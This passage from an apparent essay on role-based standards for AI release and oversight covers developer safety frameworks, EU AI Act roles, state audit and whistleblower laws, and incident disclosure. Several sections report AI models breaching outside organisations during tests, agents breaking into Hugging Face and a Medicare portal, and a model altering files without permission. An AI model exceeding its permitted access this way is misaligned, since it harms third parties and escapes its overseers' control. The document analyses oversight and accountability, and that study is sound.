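So the same model could be fit for a supervised trial and unfit for general release, although its function is the same in both. Supporters of the functional view can accept this and recommend a gradual release, since a good tool suits the conditions in which people use it. They may add that engineers routinely derive tolerances from function. A lift has to carry people, so its cables must be many times stronger than the load requires. But physics determines only how likely a cable of a given strength is to snap. Legislators, insurers and engineers had to decide how unlikely that should be, with the passengers' lives in mind. AI companies have to make the same kind of decision with much less experience of what goes wrong.

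### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks that describe when they will hold a model back. A commitment in such a framework may be a duty of the company's role, such as publishing test results, a moral limit that holds whatever other companies do, or a competitive condition that makes the company's restraint depend on what its rivals do.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was mostly a moral limit. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But under a footnote in the 2025 version,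 Anthropic might decide to lower its requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

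The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which the current version defines roughly as models that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control or until it no longer believes it has the lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If one competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

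These conditions concern competitors, and they don't cover a rival that is close behind and careless. If the company in the release case adopted the same policy, with its rival six weeks away, it would be committed to waiting only if it had strong evidence that the rival was careful. Even then, the commitment might not apply, because the company's model might not count as highly capable.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. When Anthropic (2026) first clarified this in April, it explained that it had always been free to pause and that the substance of the policy had not significantly changed. That is accurate, but the company is still not required to pause in those cases, so it could decide against a pause without breaking its word.

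Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The first was that governments had been slow to act. The second was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The third reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

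The point about ambiguity is good, and it applies to anyone who wants to set a failure rate in advance. The argument from impossibility is weaker. Anthropic could always have complied with the old policy by not building the model, so the policy did not require impossible security, though keeping that promise would have meant a very large sacrifice. The real argument for dropping it is that stopping alone might make the world less safe. This is a version of the replaceability argument and depends on the same uncertain estimates about rivals.

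Anthropic does restrict its own use of that argument. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The company must also describe how its rivals' safeguards compare with its own, and it promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the total risk. These demanding duties of the role make it harder to use a rival as an excuse without anyone noticing.

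The policy's general test for acceptable risk is whether the benefits to the world justify it. This standard is moral rather than functional because it doesn't depend on what an AI company is for. Applbaum would object that the test only adds up gains and losses, so a risk could pass even if some of the people exposed to it had no reason to accept it.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. On their own, these rules are moral limits. They address only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed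 to halting development until it had specified them.

A further clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

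The clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has acted. OpenAI emphasised this requirement when it announced the change. In the release case, the rival is still six weeks away, so the clause would not yet permit the company to lower its safeguards.

But the remaining conditions may not prevent a gradual decline. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop only 90. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91 and still be more protective than the rival, although nine times as many dangerous requests would succeed. It would have to show that the overall risk hardly rises, and it could argue that most people making these requests would otherwise have used the rival's model. If other companies made the same argument, the whole industry could end up only slightly safer than its least protective company.

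Neither framework helps much with the fault in the release case, because a model that alters files without permission does damage, but usually far less than a catastrophe would. OpenAI says it deals with smaller harms elsewhere, and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it takes them seriously. The chief executive in the release case says that company policy permits release, but that may be only because the people who wrote the policy were thinking about bioweapons.

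### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Company leaders choose the group's members and can decide without it, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The head of safety in the release case would have more power at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

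A functional standard can support some conclusions about who should decide whether to release a model. Whoever decides has to understand the tests, and someone has to make the final decision, or the company will never release anything. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor judge of reasons to delay it. These reasons might justify giving the head of safety a veto, but they don't show that anyone inside the company is entitled to accept a risk on behalf of strangers. Showing that would require the kind of justification that Williams asked states to give their subjects. Anthropic accepts part of this, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

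A developer that decides whether to release a model can also write the standard for that decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had in July dissolved the team responsible for the framework. The 2025 text did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI described them in the same post that announced GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. Those safeguards may be adequate, but outsiders will wonder whether OpenAI would have chosen the same ones before it knew the model's level.

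### The disagreement over pace

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies said the whole industry should slow down. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate, according to the news agency ANI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Some employees had asked for a slower pace in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

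Amodei's proposal assumes that a developer's job includes helping create conditions in which its competitors can be careful too. This fits the reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy. If a company can't safely stop alone, it has some duty to try to get everyone to stop together.

OpenAI put more weight on the public. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a company blog post about AI that improves itself without human involvement. OpenAI thinks nobody should pursue such AI until it is safe, and it wrote that the decision to proceed at all must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". On this account, developers provide evidence and build safeguards, but they don't have the authority to make the largest decisions about speed. OpenAI still decides how fast to train its own models.

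Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His view assumes that each company is responsible for its own products, as a carmaker is for its brakes. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports his view because it shows that a company can hold back a faulty model without an agreement. The support is limited, though, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

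President Trump opposed any slowdown. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had earlier written that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. On this view, developers should build AI and leave restraint to the elected president. Hegseth made a similar argument about military uses of Claude. The argument would be more persuasive if the president had set limits for developers to follow, because they would then have a decision to defer to.

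Zuckerberg's view doesn't account well for harms caused by the speed of the whole industry. Suppose banks need three months to repair the security flaws that a powerful new model can find, and five companies each release such a model once a year. Each company on its own leaves the banks plenty of time, but together they release a model about every ten weeks, so the banks never catch up. Testing a single model would not reveal this problem, and no company could solve it just by doing its own job well.

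A different difficulty with Amodei's view is that a slowdown agreed among the leading AI companies could protect them from competition, whatever their intentions. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, prices rise and both may profit. Business Today has also covered accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are slowing AI progress, and asked whether the aim is safety or control of the market. The risk to competition is a reason for a government to supervise the agreement, but not a reason to reject every slowdown.

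Burelli holds that a state's first function is to make decisions and enforce them. If new models arrive faster than a legislature can make and enforce rules for them, the state is failing at that function, which is a reason to slow down. But a state that falls far behind its rivals may lose the power to make its own decisions, as the Japanese lords who rejected firearms did, which is a reason to go faster. The functional standard can't settle which danger is greater without evidence about legislatures and rival states. The international cooperation that Amodei wants would ease the conflict, because a country has less to fear from going slowly if its rivals do the same.

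## What functional standards settle about oversight

A functional standard should work better for oversight than for release, because it is easier to say what overseers are for than what an AI developer is for. People can agree on how a food inspector should work without agreeing on how clean a kitchen has to be. She should arrive unannounced, look in the fridges, refuse gifts from the owner and write down what she finds. Much the same is true of evaluators who test AI models, auditors who examine a developer's procedures, and regulators who enforce the law.

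### What an auditor is for

An auditor lets other people rely on a claim they can't check themselves. In the release case, the ministry can't repeat all of the company's tests, so it wants someone to confirm that the company ran them properly and reported every failure. That person needs access to the records and the skill to understand the tests. She must not gain from a favourable result, and she must report to someone who can act on her findings.

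An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose 80 of 100 companies follow their own safety policies. A careful auditor passes 95 per cent of those that do and 10 per cent of those that don't, so she passes 78 companies, 76 of which follow their policies. A pass from her raises the ministry's confidence that a company follows its policies from 80 to about 97 per cent. An auditor who wants repeat business also passes 95 per cent of the companies that follow their policies, but he passes 90 per cent of the others too. A pass from him raises the ministry's confidence only to about 81 per cent, so the ministry learns almost nothing from it.

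This argument doesn't depend on any view about how dangerous AI is. The auditor also doesn't have to decide how many failures are too many, because she reports all three either way. The chief executive does have to decide that, so a functional standard helps the auditor more.

Burelli's theory of functions, however, doesn't obviously support this account of auditing. On his theory, the function of auditors is whatever effect has kept them in business, and companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. If audit firms last because they make their clients look respectable, then on this theory Andersen was a good auditor until Enron collapsed. One can avoid this conclusion only by saying that the function of auditors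 is to provide what the public needs from them. That is a sensible reply, and the law often supports it by requiring audits for a stated purpose. But like the justified-role view, it relies on the moral reasons for having auditors rather than on the history of audit firms.

### Providers, deployers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. If a company builds a scheduling assistant and a hospital uses it, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

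According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model. The duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a deployer becomes a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that used its scheduling assistant to decide which emergency patients doctors see first would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to give the hospital the information and technical access it needed, since the hospital can't properly test a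 system it knows little about. But these rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The division is less clear for general-purpose models. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not address who must comply when somebody modifies or fine-tunes such a model. The European Commission's guidelines partly fill this gap. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

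This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much computing the modifier used, not how dangerous the result is. Suppose the original training took 90 million hours of chip time, so the threshold is 30 million. A small firm then spends 1,000 hours training the model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. The firm is far below the threshold, and the original provider can say that the model it released was safe. The firm still has a general duty not to expose people to reckless harm, even though it isn't a provider.

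Another rule can give the provider's role to a company badly placed to perform it. If a developer outside the EU explicitly excludes European use, a company that builds the model into a European product becomes the provider, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. It is fair not to hold a developer responsible for a market it refused to serve, but the new provider may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

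The Act would also be of limited help with the ministry's request in the release case, because it doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Who audits the developers

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act's requirements for auditors are almost exactly those that follow from an auditor's purpose. The auditor must be competent in the safety of such models and have access to the necessary materials. Neither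 the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

Functional standards don't determine what the auditor should judge the company against. Under the Illinois law, she checks whether the company has complied with its own published safety framework. If the framework allows 5 failures in 100 and the model has 3, she can find that the company complied even if 5 is far too many. However, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that she must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. She might therefore criticise a company whose head of safety has no power to refuse a release.

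The developer also decides what to redact from the report before sending it to the state. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. There are good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, but those reasons apply only weakly to the regulator. A restaurant inspection would be much less useful if the restaurant could black out parts of the report before the health department read it.

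California has done more to regulate AI auditors than to require audits. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets companies pay these organizations market rates but doesn't let the payment depend on the findings. No company has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the senator who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

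A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from checking whether AI companies have the internal controls that state law requires. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work and must report any important gaps in their evidence or access. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit but may accept one afterwards. An earlier draft would have made her wait 12 months. American law requires members of a financial audit team to wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client, because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon has a reason to be lenient.

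The bill's opponents doubted that anyone yet knows how to audit AI well. At a hearing on an earlier draft, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. The enacted law partly reflects this concern, requiring auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A supporter at the same hearing compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The comparison is useful but optimistic, because accountants have had much longer to agree on how to measure profit than AI auditors have had to define a safe model.

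The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on promises. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". If he is right, the companies can't use the objection, suggested by Simmons's work, that nobody can owe the duties of a role they never accepted, because they accepted this one in public. But the companies could easily keep a promise to hire an auditor by choosing a lenient one, and nobody could sue them for that choice.

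The table shows when the main rules apply.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers document their models; those with the most advanced models also assess and reduce systemic risks | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers share duties for systems in sensitive fields | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
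| California SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers also hire an independent auditor every year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for verification organisations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
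| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the state and stay independent | Registry and ban on unregistered auditors start by 1 January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Signatories adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed on 29 September 2026; not legally enforceable |

### When tests reached outsiders

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had run tests with Irregular, an AI security contractor, and the two companies had set them up together.

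When two companies share responsibility for checking that a model can't get out of a test, it can become less likely that anyone checks. Suppose a careful check finds 90 per cent of the faults that would let the model out, and the companies' misses are independent. One company that always checks misses 10 per cent of the faults, and two that always check together miss only 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and checks only half the time, each misses 55 per cent. Together they miss about 30 per cent, three times as many as one company that always checks. A contract should therefore name the person who must confirm that the test can't reach outsiders.

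Irregular and Anthropic owed each other whatever their contract required. The three organisations were not part of that contract, but both companies owed them reasonable care because the tests could harm them. Once a breach had happened, the companies also had a duty to warn the organisations. A hospital that doesn't know about a break-in can't look for damage or change its passwords. American tort law recognises a similar duty: someone who creates an unreasonable risk, even by accident, must take reasonable care to prevent the harm once they realise what they have done.

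A contractor might hesitate to warn outsiders because it has promised its client confidentiality. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, even if that means breaking a confidence. A contractor has a weaker case for silence than a therapist, since companies don't need the same protection as patients. The contractor should normally give the client the first chance to warn people, but should warn them itself if the client refuses.

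In the second incident, OpenAI learned in 2026 that its systems had gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took weeks to tell the Australian government. A company can send a short warning on the first day and a full account later, even though it may need time to find out what happened and a false alarm would waste other people's time. The Illinois law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred, and requires only a brief description. New York also allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

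Those deadlines probably wouldn't have helped Australia, even if all three laws had been in force. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's own controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Entering a health portal without hurting anyone would probably meet neither condition. The developer reports to Illinois officials, not to the organisation whose system the model entered. It must also tell a suitable public safety authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced models report serious incidents to regulators too.

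The Australian government also had duties under the country's privacy law. An organisation that holds personal information must tell people about a breach that is likely to cause them serious harm. If the Medicare incident exposed any patients' details, the government would have had to investigate and perhaps notify those patients, but it couldn't start until it knew about the access.

OpenAI's duty to warn the government therefore didn't depend on a settled account of an AI developer's role. It had created the risk and knew about it, and the people at risk might not have known. General morality explains this duty better than a functional standard does, and it also explains why reporting to a Californian regulator would not have been enough. But it doesn't set a deadline or identify which employee should call Canberra, and a role can do both. If a company makes one person responsible for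 telling outsiders within 72 hours, nobody has to decide during a crisis who should call or how soon.

### Evaluators inside the company

An annual auditor may learn about a dangerous release months after it happened. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could solve this problem, and OpenAI has promised to do the same at its own company. In the release case, an embedded evaluator could see the three failures on the day they occurred and ask the engineer about them. This evaluator would closely resemble the continuous overseer whom Douglas thought scientists must accept if they want to be free of responsibility for the risks of their work.

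She might also find it hard to confront people she ate lunch with. American bank supervisors have long faced this difficulty, because they station examiners inside the largest banks. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to Goldman Sachs, claimed that her superiors dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied it, and she lost her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded meetings in which some of her colleagues sounded very reluctant to confront the bank. They had plenty of access to Goldman and no share in its profits, but it may still have been hard for them to be blunt with people they saw every day.

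An embedded evaluator's independence depends on the terms of her appointment. If the company pays her, can end her contract and is the only recipient of her report, she is much like another member of the safety team. She would be more independent if an outside body paid her, moved her to a different company every few years, and received her findings at the same time as the chief executive. Similarly, SB 813's criteria for verification organisations include having no operational or management dependence on the companies they assess.

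It is less clear that the evaluator should have the power to stop a release. That power might prevent a disaster, but if she approved a model that later caused damage, she would have to report on the results of her own decision. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own work because it is hard to be objective about it. It would be safer for the evaluator to report and for someone else, such as a regulator or a board committee, to have the power to stop the release. The function of oversight supports this separation, but it doesn't show how much risk whoever holds that power should accept.

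### Employees who report concerns

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has protected people who report such problems since January 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that covered employees can sue an employer that retaliates against them. New York's law on advanced AI has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

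From January 2027, Illinois will forbid developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employees must reasonably believe what they report. The law itself doesn't let anyone sue, but according to LegiScan's summary, it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Employees can sue under that act, so someone fired for such a report may still have a remedy.

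The engineer in the release case would get limited protection in Illinois, which covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes the head of safety, who already has some power over the release, but may not include an engineer who builds the model. Her fear that the model will alter strangers' files may also fall short of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she reported that the company had broken its published framework than if she reported that the framework was too lax.

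The engineer's concern could also reach the directors too late. Large developers in Illinois must have an anonymous internal reporting process, give the employee monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If she files her concern the day after a quarterly report and the company does only what the law requires, the directors might not hear of it for three months, but the rival will release its model in six weeks. A company that wants its directors to learn of urgent concerns in time has to do more than the law requires.

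Protection from dismissal doesn't settle whether an employee ought to speak out. The philosopher Richard De George thought an employee may go public if the company will do serious harm, she has told her supervisor, and she has tried everyone else inside the company who could help, including the board. She has a duty to do so if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think speaking out will bring about the necessary changes. On this account, the engineer should first take her test results to the head of safety, the chief executive and the directors. Whether she may then go public depends on how serious the harm is likely to be.

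In setting his conditions, De George assumed that an employee owes her company some loyalty and needs a strong reason to set it aside. The philosopher Ronald Duska denied this. He thought loyalty belongs in relationships such as friendship, where people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward, while a company keeps an employee only as long as she is useful to it. This seems right about many companies, but the engineer still faces a conflict. She may feel loyal to colleagues who will lose their bonuses, or to a mission she joined the company to serve. She has also promised to keep the company's secrets, and companies would find it hard to operate if employees published anything that worried them.

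Confidentiality is most defensible when it keeps information from people who merely want it, such as rivals, and least defensible when those people need it to protect themselves. That distinction would let the engineer tell the ministry about the three failures if she had tried to get the company to do so and it had refused, but it would not let her give the rival the model's training methods. She also has a reason to speak that an outsider lacks, because she helped build the model. The ethicist Michael Davis argued that a whistleblower's duty comes mainly from her own part in the wrong, since keeping quiet would make her complicit in it.

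If Collins is right that an organisation's more fundamental demands can require its members to challenge it, reporting a danger may sometimes be loyal. But a company can't rely on that argument while punishing the people who act on it, because employees who depend on their salary will notice the punishment and may keep quiet.

### Box-ticking and gaps between roles

Defined roles can also make people less careful, because someone with a list of duties may do everything on it and ignore a danger it leaves out. Studies of surgical checklists provide some evidence. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a short checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths had hardly changed across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pressed hospitals to use similar checklists.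 The studies differ in other ways, and Ontario's death rate was already low, but one plausible explanation for the different results is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

An auditor of an AI company could do the same. She could confirm that a framework exists, that the right people signed it and that the company reviewed it within the year, without asking whether anyone had used it to delay a model. Her report would be accurate, but the public would learn little from it.

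Roles can also become outdated. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, argues that much of the oversight of research dates from a time when people expected less of scientists. Scientists then had to treat experimental subjects ethically and communicate their results, but now people also expect them to benefit humanity. A review board that protects only the volunteers in a study may do its original job perfectly without considering what the results will let other people do. AI laws are changing much faster than research ethics did, but a definition of a critical safety incident that covers deaths but not a break-in may already be too narrow.

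Some of these problems come from defining a role by a list of procedures. A legislature can instead state the auditor's purpose and require her to report anything that makes the company's claims misleading, whether or not it appears on the list. AB 1405 partly does this by requiring auditors to describe what they couldn't assess. But purposes are vaguer than procedures, and a company that might face a penalty can fairly complain if it can't tell in advance what the auditor will criticise.

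Gaps between roles are harder to remove, because nobody can assign every duty in advance. Existing roles don't cover the small firm that removes a model's refusals, the contractor that assumes its client has checked, or the government that hears about a break-in weeks late. General duties are most useful in such cases. They can be vague about who should act, but someone who knows they have put others at risk can't excuse themselves by saying the task was nobody's job.

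The law can keep both kinds of duty. Under SB 813, if somebody sues a company for harm that its AI caused, a proper audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury may treat the audit as evidence of care and still find that the company was careless, much as Judge Hand did when the tug owners pointed to the custom of their trade. This makes an audit less valuable to the company, and some companies may decide not to buy one. But if a favourable audit were a complete defence, companies would have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient auditor on the register.
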